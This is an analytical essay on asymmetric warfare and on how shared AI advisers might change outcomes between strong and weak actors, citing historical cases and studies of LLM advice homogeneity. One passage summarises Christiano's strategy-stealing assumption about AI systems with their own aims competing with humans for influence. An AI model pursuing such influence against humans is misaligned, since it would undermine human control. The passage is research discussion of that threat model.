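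In the South African War of 1899–1902, the stronger side was the last to change strategy. Britain attacked the two Boer republics directly, and its leaders expected to win by Christmas. The Boers had modern rifles, moved faster and knew more about their enemy, but the British had far more men and took Bloemfontein, the first Boer capital, in March 1900. The Boers then switched to guerrilla war. According to Arreguín-Toft, Britain could then send more troops and carry on as before, offer terms that let the Boers save face, or attack Boer civilians. It chose the last. The army burned farms and put families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, although the British had not intended those deaths.

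According to the theory, the Boers should have answered barbarism by returning to regular warfare, but they could not because they had already lost the regular war. Hartigan saw this as a general weakness in Arreguín-Toft's analysis, which treats each pairing of strategies separately even though an early defeat can leave a side without the forces to switch to the best response. Better advice could still have helped the Boer commanders who had counted on British restraint, since an adviser who foresaw the camps might have told them to seek terms instead.

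The case is also weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. Arreguín-Toft counted the camps as an indirect approach, which makes the British victory a same-approach win for the strong side. Hartigan defined an indirect attack more strictly, as one aimed mainly at the enemy's will. The camps worked mainly by depriving the guerrillas of people and supplies, so they would probably count as direct under Hartigan's definition. The war would then be an opposite-approach conflict that the strong side won.

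### The strong side's answer to guerrilla war

In Arreguín-Toft's scheme, the strong side matches guerrilla war with barbarism, which he defined as a strategy that breaks the laws of war. The two sides therefore do not have equally usable options, because a weak actor can fight as guerrillas without breaking those laws. Some governments will refuse to use barbarism for reasons of conscience, and an adviser that respected the law could not recommend it. If a strong actor rules out barbarism, it can only use direct attack, so any weak actor able to wage guerrilla war can create a mismatch whenever it wants.

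Politics can restrain governments that have no such scruples. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse exposed the South African camps, and the scandal nearly forced Britain out of the war. Arreguín-Toft thought Britain stayed in the war only because the news took so long to affect politics at home, and that digital communications have made such delays much shorter. He considered democracies more vulnerable than dictatorships to this pressure. Equal advice could therefore help a weak actor more against a democracy than against a dictatorship with an identical army.

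It is also doubtful that barbarism works. Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article objected mainly to its political results. *The [F]utility of Barbarism* (2003) was harsher, concluding that barbarism makes military operations costlier and riskier and damages the peace that follows. He based this on a statistical analysis of interstate and colonial wars and on case studies of the German occupation of the Balkans and Yugoslavia's campaign in Kosovo. His 2005 book kept the prediction that barbarism defeats guerrillas but added that it rarely works even militarily. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, the strong side has no reliable matching strategy, and the 23.2% figure is too low for wars in which the weak side fights as guerrillas.

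Arreguín-Toft's own example of a match that failed is the Soviet war in Afghanistan. From 1983 Soviet forces attacked the civilian population, eventually killing or displacing about half of it, but they withdrew in 1989 without winning. He attributed the failure to the guerrillas' bases in Pakistan and Iran and to the weapons and intelligence they received from abroad. An adviser could have pointed out that the strategy would fail while the border stayed open, but sealing it proved impossible.

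Lawful alternatives include what Arreguín-Toft called conciliation, which covers bribes, amnesties, power sharing and political reform. He left it out of his four strategies because he saw it as a way to end a war rather than win it, though he found that it had affected the outcome of eight conflicts. In Ethiopia, conciliation worked better than anything else the Italians tried after capturing the capital in 1936. But they had already used mustard gas and mass murder, and he judged that this had made the resistance too expensive for Italy to buy off. A strong actor would need advice to conciliate at the start of a war, before its own conduct made conciliation unworkable.

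Hartigan counted winning people over as an indirect attack, since it removes the enemy's will to fight. In Malaya, the British lacked the money to send more troops against a communist insurgency, so they turned to other methods. They promised to grant independence once the fighting stopped, which took away one of the main reasons for joining the rebels. Arreguín-Toft's case list records the war as a victory for the strong side. The insurgents did fail to take power, but the British gave up the colony. Better advice for strong actors might produce more victories of this kind, which would lower the weak side's recorded success rate while giving many of its supporters much of what they wanted.

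In reviewing the 2005 book, Schu asked why weak actors would have learned from one another's successes after 1945 when strong actors did not. Schu saw no reason for the difference unless guerrilla war has no really effective counterstrategy. If that is true, equal advice should help any weak actor able to wage guerrilla war. Malaya and the US marines' work with villagers in Vietnam suggest that lawful counterstrategies exist, but a well-advised strong actor could still decide that either method would cost too much or take too long.

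### Copying a rival's strategy

Matching an opponent's approach is a loose form of copying it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered what would follow if a side could always copy its rival's strategy in proportion to its own resources. His subject was a future contest between humans and AI systems with their own aims. Suppose the AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems can, by symmetry each should end up with an equal share, leaving humans with 99%.

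The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy AI systems could use to gain influence, a group of humans with the same resources has a comparable one. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Christiano offered the assumption as a starting point and discussed ways it could fail.

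If Christiano's reasoning held in war, the underdog would have no advantage left. The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and armed forces, so it could in principle have formed ten groups of North Vietnam's size, each with an equally good strategy. North Vietnam would then have been one of eleven equal competitors for a single prize, with a one in eleven, or 9%, chance of winning. The comparison is rough, because the United States committed only a small part of its strength and wars destroy much of what the sides are fighting over. Still, Christiano's reasoning closely resembles Arreguín-Toft's account of same-approach wars. In both, superior resources decide the outcome once the weaker side can no longer do anything that the stronger side cannot.

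Equal advice makes the assumption more plausible in one respect, since both sides would have the skill to work out what the other was doing. But their positions would still differ. A foreign occupier usually lacks the sanctuary and the friendly population that guerrilla war requires. American soldiers in a Vietnamese village could not pass for farmers, however well they understood the Vietcong's methods. The closest substitute was to work through local allies, as the marines did. That depended on the villagers' cooperation, and its success drew attention to the South Vietnamese government's failure to protect its own people.

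The occupier's position also explains why two sides can use the "same approach" and still act so differently. Strong actors have turned to barbarism partly because they could not copy the guerrillas' methods.

Weak actors also have difficulty copying the strategies of strong ones. North Vietnam could not answer the American bombing with a smaller campaign of its own, because it had no way to reach American cities. A blockade needs a navy that can close a port, and a tenth of such a navy may achieve nothing. A side can copy a strategy in proportion to its resources only if the strategy still works on a smaller scale.

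Position can matter even when both sides fight with regular forces. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, Russia was much stronger than Japan when they went to war in 1904. Both used a direct approach, so Russia should have won. It lost because the key battles took place at sea, where Japan was stronger, and because Japan could more easily ship troops to the fighting. Excellent advice might have persuaded Russia to avoid the war, but it would not have given Russia control of the sea.

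## Innovation and surprise when both sides consult similar AI

A weak actor that cannot change its broad approach can still invent new methods within it, as North Vietnamese units did when they learned to fight so close to American troops that the Americans could not use artillery. A new method's value depends on how much it achieves each month and how many months the opponent takes to counter it. The opponent has to notice the method, think of an answer, and then equip and train its forces. AI advice could greatly shorten the noticing and thinking, but it would do less to shorten the equipping and training.

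### Bombs and armour in Iraq

*Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare* (Dominic Johnson, 2009) describes a race of this kind in the Iraq war after 2003. The insurgents' first attacks were scattered, but they soon turned to car bombs and roadside bombs. American troops responded by bolting metal plates onto their vehicles. The insurgents then built bombs that could pierce armour, and the US brought in vehicles with hulls that deflected blasts. When insurgents became able to shoot down helicopters, pilots started flying at night.

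These counters must have taken very different amounts of time. Flying at night requires little more than an order and some training, while fielding a new vehicle means designing, building and shipping it. Better body armour had been available since 2003 but was slow to reach the troops. A Pentagon study in 2005 found that 80% of the marines who had died of upper-body wounds could have survived with it. The Americans already knew that better armour was the answer, so a cleverer adviser would have saved few of those marines unless it could also have sped up the supply.

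Strong actors innovate too, and weak ones then have to find a counter. Militants without air defences could do little to stop American drones directly, but *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) cites evidence that they used vehicles less after 2011, when strikes on vehicles had peaked. They could make this change without manufacturing anything.

Dominic Johnson compared such contests to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's Alice stories, in which Alice runs as fast as she can and stays in the same place. Biologists use the name for rivals, such as hosts and viruses, that keep adapting to each other without either getting ahead. As evidence, Johnson pointed out that the number of enemy soldiers killed for each American killed in Vietnam showed no clear trend from 1966 to 1968, although the US sent far more troops. The equivalent ratio for Iraq did not improve from 2003 to 2006. This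 is weak evidence of a race, because the ratio would also stay flat if neither side learned anything.

### Measuring the race

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, looked for the race in the dates of attacks. The team, which included the physicist Neil Johnson, took each province of Afghanistan and Iraq separately. They listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier and measured the intervals between them. They then fitted a formula that manufacturers use to describe how workers speed up with practice:

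τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

Here τ₁ is the interval between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the nth interval, and b is the rate of escalation. If b is 0, the intervals stay the same. If b is 0.5, the hundredth interval is a tenth as long as the first, and if b is 1, it is a hundredth as long. If b is negative, fatal days are becoming rarer.

To explain the values of b they found, they imagined that the insurgents have a lead over the military, which grows when insurgents find something new and shrinks when the military counters it. Fatal days become more frequent as the lead grows. If the military never counters anything, the lead grows at every step and b is 1. If it counters everything quickly, the lead and b both stay near zero. If each side is equally likely to gain the next step, as in a series of coin tosses, the typical size of the lead grows with the square root of the number of steps, and b is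 0.5.

The provinces' values varied widely around 0.5. About half the provinces had too few fatal days to analyse, and the team took these to be the places where the military had stayed ahead. In Iraq the intervals generally began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge, so the stronger side could evidently catch up.

The model used by Neil Johnson's team gives a value of 0.5 when neither side is better at adapting, although the team linked these results to the idea that a weak side survives by adapting quickly. If the two sides were equally good at adapting, attacks became more frequent in some provinces because chance favored the insurgents there. Equal advice would then change little, provided that it left both sides equally good at adapting.

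They also found that b was higher in provinces where the first interval, τ₁, was longer (b = 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25). This let them forecast fatal days years ahead from the first interval alone, and even their worst forecasts had the right order of magnitude. In the version published in *Science*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) reported that early intervals also indicated the later pace of attacks by terrorist groups worldwide.

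The team suggested that the provinces followed a common pattern because insurgents copied successful tactics from one another. Random error in fitting the curves may also explain part of the pattern. The two formulas together imply that every province reaches an interval of about 24 days at around its thirteenth interval, whatever the first interval was. If most provinces had similar intervals by then, fitting error would produce much the same pattern, because a curve that starts too high has to fall more steeply to reach the same point.

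A rival explanation for the escalation is growth in group size. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied 910 organisations active between 1968 and 2008 and found that they also attacked more often over time, with an exponent equivalent to a b of about 1. They argued that attacks attract recruits, who form new cells, and that more cells can plan more attacks at once without any cell becoming faster or cleverer. Among the 80 groups with usable size estimates, larger groups had shorter gaps between attacks. Growth alone would produce an exponent of 1, and learning should push it higher, so they concluded that learning played a lesser role.

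Their explanation is easier to test than one based on an abstract lead, but it is not proved. Their size estimates were only orders of magnitude, and they did not count the insurgents in each Afghan or Iraqi province. An exponent of 1 could also come from some learning combined with slower recruitment. Still, their study is a good reason not to treat more frequent attacks as a sign of inventiveness. If manpower sets the pace of attacks, better ideas will make less difference than more people. They thought even cyber-attacks would remain tied to human labour "without advances in general artificial intelligence", which suggests that an AI able to carry out the work would matter more than one that only advised on it.

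### Who can use a new idea

Michael Kenney (2006), in *From Pablo to Osama*, compared how Colombian drug traffickers, militants and the agencies pursuing them learn from experience. He called the result competitive adaptation. Traffickers changed their practices under pressure and kept the routines that worked, which made them harder to eliminate. He thought governments tended to repeat familiar enforcement strategies without asking whether they worked.

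The traffickers' need for secrecy also limited their learning. Many networks split their workers into small groups that knew little about one another, so that one arrest would not expose everybody, but this made it hard for the groups to share experience. Miguel Rodríguez-Orejuela, who led one of the largest networks in Cali, managed even small details himself, which required constant communication. American investigators recorded his incriminating calls with subordinates, and prosecutors used the transcripts in court. A secret organisation using an AI adviser would face a similar problem. It could get better advice by giving the AI more information, but collecting that information in one place would make a leak far more damaging.

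In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, a later study for the US Department of Justice, Kenney (2008) was less impressed by the weak side's ability to adapt. He interviewed 88 people in Britain and Spain, including officials, activists and some current or former militants. He found that militants did learn, but "not particularly well". They made basic mistakes even in their deadliest attacks. Most of their changes were small adjustments to communications or targets, and they seldom reconsidered their strategy.

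Kenney (2010) distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from practical skill, which comes only with experience, and argued that the internet conveys technical knowledge much better. An AI adviser that responds to questions may do better than a written manual, but it cannot practise for its users. A side with little experience, whether a new army unit or a militant group, may therefore receive excellent ideas that it cannot carry out.

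Money is another obstacle. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that an actor needs enough money to buy or build an innovation, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. According to FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of his book, his cases ranged from battleships and nuclear weapons to suicide attacks, and he showed that expensive innovations can favour richer countries. A poor movement could learn about aircraft carriers from an AI adviser and still be unable to afford one.

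The part of the theory about organisations is more disputed. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli re-examined the spread of suicide attacks and found that it did not support Horowitz's theory. They thought that groups adopted the method because they faced technologically superior enemies, so need mattered as well as capacity. They also disagreed with Horowitz about how to measure a group's flexibility. He had used its age, but they argued in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars, that size was a better measure. If need largely decides whether a group adopts a new method, advice could matter more than Horowitz's theory implies, because a group in trouble would be quick to act on it.

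### What advice does to the delay

AI advisers would probably give both sides more ideas and help each recognise what the other was doing. Whether the weak side benefits depends on what kind of counter the strong side needs. Suppose a weak actor introduces a new method every six months, and the strong actor takes three months to recognise each one and devise an answer. If the answer is new equipment, supplying it takes another nine months. If AI then lets the weak actor introduce a method every three months and the strong actor find an answer in ten days, but equipment still takes nine months to supply, the effect depends on the answer. The average number of methods without a working counter, which is the total delay divided by the time between new methods, rises from two to about three when the answer is new equipment and falls from 0.5 to about 0.1 when it isn't. The inputs are invented,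 and only the direction of the change matters.

| Strong actor's counter | Uncountered methods before AI | Uncountered methods when both sides have AI |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment, after nine months to supply it | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| New behaviour, with almost no time to introduce it | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Equal advice helps the weak actor if the strong one has to wait for its factories to produce new equipment, but hurts it if the strong one only has to change its habits. The gain in the top row also depends on the weak actor doubling its pace. If it still takes six months to introduce each method, because it lacks people or practice rather than ideas, the figure for equipment falls from 2.0 to 1.6. The work of Kenney and of Clauset and Gleditsch suggests that militant groups are often limited in this way.

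The same reasoning applies in reverse to a strong actor's innovations. A weak actor that can't afford new equipment has to respond mainly by changing its behaviour, as militants apparently did when they cut back on using vehicles, so recognising an innovation sooner would help it a good deal.

AI advice could also reduce some of weak actors' advantages in learning. Dominic Johnson thought they should adapt faster for three reasons. Their fighters are more varied, so they try more things. The stronger enemy puts them under greater pressure, which quickly eliminates poor methods. And they stay on the same ground for years, while foreign soldiers go home after short tours and take their experience with them. An AI system that kept the records of every departing unit could preserve much of what a foreign army now loses. And if all the weak side's fighters consulted the same model, they might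 think more alike, which is the loss of variety that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat feared for commanders.

### Does everyone get the same advice?

The best-known evidence that AI advisers favour the same strategies comes from business. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, gave each of seven language models seven choices between two strategies, repeating each choice 50 times. One choice was between offering a distinctive product and competing on low cost, and another was between using technology to replace workers and using it to help them.

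Nearly all the models leaned the same way on most of the dilemmas, preferring distinctive products, helping workers and long-term plans. They differed noticeably only on whether to explore new markets or make more of existing ones. Romasanta and colleagues called this advice "trendslop" because it followed management fashion. They attribute it to the models learning from a great deal of text in which words like "collaboration" sound good and "commoditization" bad. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) likewise traces both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often patterns appear in their training text.

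Romasanta and colleagues then tried to change the advice, using only ChatGPT-5. In more than 15,000 trials, they varied the wording and the order of the options, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward. On the dilemmas about distinctive products and helping workers, no change made the favoured answer even 2% less likely. On the other five, the changes moved the answers by an average of 22%, in either direction, mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order alone made the favoured answer 19% less likely. Another 15,000 trials added details about the company, such as whether it was a bank or a start-up, which moved the answers by only 11% on average.

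The shared preferences are not necessarily mistakes. Romasanta and colleagues do not report how human consultants would have answered, and long-term planning may well be the better choice for most companies when the adviser knows little else about them. The effect of order is harder to defend, because the order of the options has nothing to do with their merits. The small effect of context is also worrying for anyone in an unusual position, as weak actors often are.

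When ChatGPT did not have to choose between two strategies, it often recommended doing both at once. Romasanta and colleagues considered this a trap, because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up being neither. In a conflict, such advice would be worse for the weak side. The United States could keep a regular army in Vietnam while attacking the guerrillas' networks, but a small movement that divides its few people between two plans may fail at both. A preference for long-term plans, however, would suit many weak actors, who often gain from delay.

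These business questions involved no opponent, so the answers show a tendency in the models more than a likely result in war. Broader tests also found similar answers across models. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions people had asked chatbots and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. They scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. When a single model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

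In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of randomly paired answers, which is very low, as a reference point. But two answers to the same question share a subject and a format, so they will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-question pairs with different ideas still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Nobody had measured how similar human answers would be.

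They also repeated the original study's main example with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked each model for a metaphor about time 50 times, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a weaver. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. So the models can produce unusual answers, but an ordinary prompt will usually get the common one.

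### Guessing what the opponent's adviser will recommend

Opponents want opposite things, so a shared model will not usually give them the same plan. Similar advice is dangerous mainly because it is easy to guess. Either side can describe the other's position to the model and ask what someone in that position should do. If the other side uses a similar model and follows its advice, the reply will forecast its plan. Someone who guessed "river" for each of the metaphors would have been right about four times in five.

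Such a forecast could give either side a large advantage. In the earlier example based on Arreguín-Toft's win rates, a weak actor that mixed its two approaches evenly won 43.4% of its wars. If its adviser recommended the same approach 90% of the time and the strong actor prepared for that approach, the weak actor would win only 27.2%. If the strong actor were the predictable one, the weak actor would win 59.6%. These figures are only as reliable as the example, but they show that a shared model could help whichever side follows its adviser less predictably.

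It isn't obvious which side would forecast better. A strong actor has more surveillance and can afford to query a model thousands of times with different assumptions about what it doesn't know. A weak actor can often read its opponent's budget and military doctrine and follow its political arguments in the press. But a weak actor may have only one or two workable plans, which its opponent could guess with little help from a model. Neither Romasanta and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind.

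Private information makes forecasting harder. If a movement knows that a garrison's officers are ready to change sides, its adviser may recommend a plan that the government's copy of the same model would never suggest. Context had only a small effect in the business trials, but that is weak evidence against this point, because knowing that a company is a bank rarely settles whether it should compete on price, while knowing that officers will defect can determine which plan is best.

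A side can also make itself unpredictable on purpose by asking a model for several good plans and rolling dice to choose one. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier studies that tested the variety of models' answers by asking for random numbers or names, but a side that rolls dice doesn't need a model that randomises well. The method takes little effort, although it works only if the plans are of roughly equal quality, and a leader may struggle to tell followers that dice chose the plan for which they are risking their lives. Prompting for variety should help to produce the list of plans, but Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much the answers differed, which is little evidence of whether unusual plans would be any good.

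Newer models may give less conventional advice. The river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of the answers from 43 older models in the original study and in 80.5% of those from the 15 newer ones. The wording of the question and the kinds of model also differed, so the drop may not mean that newer models are less conventional. A better reason to expect originality is that AI systems have now proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which they could not have done by repeating popular opinions. Much simpler programs have found unexpected tactics too. Dominic Johnson described computer-controlled fighters in the video game Quake 3 that improved through random variation and selection. Some learned to follow close behind an opponent while dodging from side to side, and human players found the improved fighters much harder to beat.

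People can quickly and clearly tell whether an idea works in mathematics and games, but not in war. An original plan may also fail to surprise the enemy. Two people who ask the same model to prove the same theorem may both receive the same new proof. Similarly, a model might devise a plan that no human strategist had considered, and then describe it to the enemy's staff when they ask what to expect.

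## Why strong actors fail to adapt, and whether advice would change that

A strong actor that can foresee its opponent's next move still has to change its own behaviour, and strong actors often fail to. Some don't know of a better strategy. Others don't realise that their current one is failing, because their own officials send them false reports. An army built for one kind of war may be unable to fight another. And leaders may know what would work but refuse to do it because they would lose power or money. These failures look the same to an opponent, who sees the strong side keep doing something that isn't working, but good advice would fix some of them much more easily than others.

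### What the Americans already knew in Vietnam

Ignorance is the easiest cause for an adviser to remove, so it matters how often it was the obstacle. American strategy in Vietnam assumed that North Vietnam would stop supporting the war in the South once it had suffered enough casualties. Nobody knew how many would be enough, and according to Arreguín-Toft the search for this breaking point bitterly divided President Johnson's administration. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded that reaching it would mean virtual genocide. An adviser who had shown this convincingly in 1965 might have changed the decision to fight a ground war. But American troops stayed until 1973, so ignorance of what reaching the breaking point would require cannot explain the last six years.

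In *The Army and Vietnam* (1986), Andrew Krepinevich, then an army major, blamed the Army's failure to adapt. He found that the Army had plain evidence of how the enemy fought but did not act on it. According to Woodslane, a bookseller that carries the book, soldiers in combat understood early that this was a different kind of war, but the generals discounted their reports. An AI adviser that agreed with those soldiers would have told the generals something they had already heard.

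It is also unclear what the best advice would have been. Colonel Harry Summers, whose view HistoryNet contrasts with Krepinevich's, thought the guerrillas were a distraction that allowed North Vietnam's regular army to win the decisive battles. On that reading, the Americans should have worried less about guerrillas and more about Hanoi. A superhuman strategist might have known which officer was right, but generals who disliked its answer could have found respected colleagues who agreed with them. Advice would probably reduce ignorance most in the first months of a war, before the fighting has produced evidence and before anyone has a reputation to defend.

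### False reports from below

An adviser also depends on the information it receives. In autocracies that information is often bad, which is why Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) doubted in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI would make dictators wiser. They argued that it could undermine autocratic regimes "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Farrell (2023) restated the reasoning in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Officials manipulate any statistic that affects their careers, and a machine learning system trained on those statistics will repeat the error. Democracies have the same problem, but they also have more critics who are free to point it out. Farrell called these arguments "plausibility claims" and turned to a political scientist, Eddie Yang, for better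 evidence.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. After decades of censorship, people avoid writing what they think, so the posts contained few examples of what a censor would need to recognise in a crisis. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved the model. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it a good deal. Yang uses the term "authoritarian data problem" to mean that the more a government represses people, the less it can learn about them from its data. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that people also switch to coded language, which makes useful data even scarcer.

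Yang's result is partly out of date, because today's language models are trained on enormous amounts of uncensored text and should identify forbidden opinions much better than the model in the test. But they still can't measure how many people in a particular province currently hold those opinions if those people keep quiet. An uprising can therefore still surprise a government that has an excellent AI adviser, just as uprisings surprised the rulers of East Germany and Tunisia, who had none.

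Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue, partly on arithmetical grounds, that better AI will never solve the problem. Suppose a surveillance system is 99% accurate and one person in ten thousand is a real threat to the regime. In a city of a million, the system will catch 99 of the 100 real threats and flag about 10,000 innocent people, so about 99% of those it flags will be innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian say no amount of computing power can change this, which is too strong. If false alarms became a hundred times rarer, about half of those flagged would be real threats.

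Their argument about officials is better. Local officials hide unrest when national leaders demand stability and exaggerate it when those leaders demand vigilance. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. Anyone in Beijing who relied on those codes would have mistaken the depositors for infection risks. Computer output also looks more authoritative than an official's word, so leaders may question it less.

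An AI adviser could catch some of these lies by comparing officials' reports with satellite images, prices and other sources the officials do not control. It also has no career to protect. But it would help most with physical facts, such as whether a road is open, and least with private loyalties, on which guerrilla wars and uprisings largely depend. A weak actor would therefore keep part of this advantage against a repressive government, but much less of it against an open society.

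### Armies built for another war

Even a government with accurate information has to fight with the forces it has, and Arreguín-Toft observed that it cannot convert them quickly. Krepinevich traced the US Army's difficulty in Vietnam to what he called its Army Concept. According to Kirkus Reviews, this concept combined a focus on conventional war with heavy use of firepower to keep American casualties low. It had suited the two world wars and, to a lesser degree, Korea.

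The second part of the concept shows why commanders might resist even very good advice. Fighting guerrillas with light infantry and less artillery could win over more villagers, but it could also get more American soldiers killed in the short run. A commander would have to accept those deaths for a benefit that might come years later, while the public at home was already losing patience.

Other organisations had the same problem as the Army. Robert Komer, who worked on Vietnam in Johnson's White House and later in Saigon, argued in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972) that large organisations keep performing the routines they know, whether or not these suit the task. People repeatedly proposed changes in Vietnam, with little effect. The Alexander Hamilton Society's short guide to the study, also titled *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, notes that Komer found the same habit in the civilian aid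 agencies, which also failed to develop an effective approach in the villages. Komer's remedy was partly to bypass the existing bureaucracies. In 1967 he took charge of CORDS, a new organisation that put the civilian and military village programmes under one command.

As with new equipment, AI advice would speed up planning for such changes more than training for them. Senior officers who had built their careers on tanks and artillery would still decide whom to promote. Machines might eventually reduce the delay, because an army can update a drone's software much faster than it can retrain an officer.

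But some of what looks like rigidity is a reasonable choice. Arreguín-Toft pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other as the main threat and expected to fight in Europe, so it made sense for both to build armies for that war. A superb adviser to the American government in 1960 might well have told it to keep preparing for Europe and accept that it would do badly in places like Vietnam. North Vietnam would still have benefited. Equal advice cannot remove an advantage that comes from the strong side having more important concerns elsewhere.

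### Governments that ignored good advice

Governments fighting insurgents have often had knowledgeable outside advisers, usually American. These governments were strong actors compared with the rebels, and their record is the closest thing to a historical test of whether such advice works.

The political scientist Walter Ladwig studied three of them in his 2017 book *The Forgotten Front*: the Philippines from 1946 to 1954, South Vietnam from 1955 to 1963, and El Salvador from 1979 to 1991. He looked at cases where the United States wanted a reform and the local government opposed it. The Americans could use inducement, giving aid and public support in the hope of cooperation, or conditionality, withholding aid until the government complied. Byers (2018), in *The Forgotten Front (Book Review)*, reports that governments almost always complied when the aid had conditions and never did when it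 came as an inducement. The campaign succeeded in the Philippines, where the Americans relied on conditions, and failed in South Vietnam, where they tried conditions only twice.

El Salvador is the most informative of the three because American policy kept changing. In Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), Ladwig wrote that the Carter administration attached conditions to its aid and had some success in pushing for elections. The Reagan administration then tried friendly persuasion, which failed. At the end of 1983, Vice President George H. W. Bush delivered a secret ultimatum, and political reforms followed, including the election of a civilian president in 1984. When the Americans relaxed the pressure, reform stopped and political violence grew again.

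The governments had good reasons to resist. American advisers typically wanted them to end patronage, reform the economy and make the army more professional. Ladwig (2016), in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, explains that such reforms would have undermined the power of the people who had to carry them out. El Salvador's ruling families controlled the land and the export crops and relied on the army to protect both, so following the advice could be as dangerous for them as losing to the rebels.

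Three countries are a small sample, and the United States may have attached conditions mainly when a government was desperate enough to accept them. In a review for ISSF, David Ucko found Ladwig's main conclusion somewhat obvious and its implications for policy "far from clear". The rejected advice may also not have been very good. The subtitle of *Take the Money and Run*, a Belfer Center paper on the Salvadoran war, lists "Stubborn Elites, Limited Reforms, Violence" alongside "Success". If the Salvadoran government could survive without most of the reforms, its leaders may have understood their situation better than the Americans did.

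Even so, Ladwig's findings are discouraging for AI advice. Governments had usually heard the Americans' advice long before they complied, and they complied because the Americans could withhold money and weapons, which an AI adviser cannot do.

*Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (Biddle, Macdonald and Baker, 2017) reached a similar conclusion in a wider study of American military assistance. It found that when the United States trained, advised and equipped foreign armies instead of sending large forces of its own, the benefits were usually modest, mainly because the two governments wanted different things. The United States wanted its partner to have a capable army for fighting insurgents or terrorists. The partner's leaders were often more afraid of that army than of the insurgents, so they preferred loyal officers to good ones and divided the command to prevent a coup.

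The United States spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's security forces between 2003 and 2011. *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (Biddle, 2017) recounts that Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki replaced the few non-political officers the Americans had managed to install, and that the army stopped much of its realistic training. In June 2014 the army collapsed at Mosul when Islamic State attacked with only a fraction of the army's nominal strength. The weak actor clearly benefited from the strong one's rigidity, even though the strong one had received years of expert advice on how to avoid it.

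AI advice might have fared differently from American advice. American advisers served American interests, and Maliki suspected the officers they had trained of being a tool of American influence. An AI adviser working for Maliki could have started from his own goal of staying in power. It might then have recommended much the same purge, or it might have warned him that an army too weak to hold Mosul would also cost him his office, as it did that August. Better advice could show leaders where they have misjudged their interests, though it would not change those interests.

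Governments in general also ignore advice less often than Biddle's cases suggest. The United States gives less military aid to countries whose interests are close to its own, judging by their votes at the United Nations, because well-governed countries seldom need it. Even fearful rulers make exceptions, and Biddle notes that South Vietnam and the Philippines were more willing to accept professional training for special forces units, which were too small to upset the balance of power at home. Rebels could therefore face a few very competent units within a generally poor army.

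### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre minister

Rulers have another reason to avoid good advisers, which Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). The political economist Scott Gehlbach credits them with the first formal model of the choice between loyalty and competence in a dictatorship. In the model, a vizier (a chief minister in some Muslim states) may get the chance to join a plot against the ruler. A competent vizier is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots will succeed.

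An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose half of all plots would succeed if the minister joined. Joining a successful plot is worth 1 to the minister, joining a failed one is worth -3 because the ruler executes traitors, and staying loyal is worth 0. A mediocre minister cannot tell which plots would succeed and would lose 1 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A competent minister can tell and joins only those. The ruler is safe with the mediocre minister but would fall to half of the plots with the competent one.

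Harsher punishment does not help, because the competent minister joins a plot only when the ruler is about to lose the power to punish anyone. Large rewards for loyalty are also unreliable, because nobody can force a dictator to keep a promise. Egorov and Sonin concluded that weak and insecure dictators are especially likely to choose mediocre ministers. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of them called their analysis a "toy model", meaning that it is useful for getting a rough idea of how such governments work but not for making precise forecasts.

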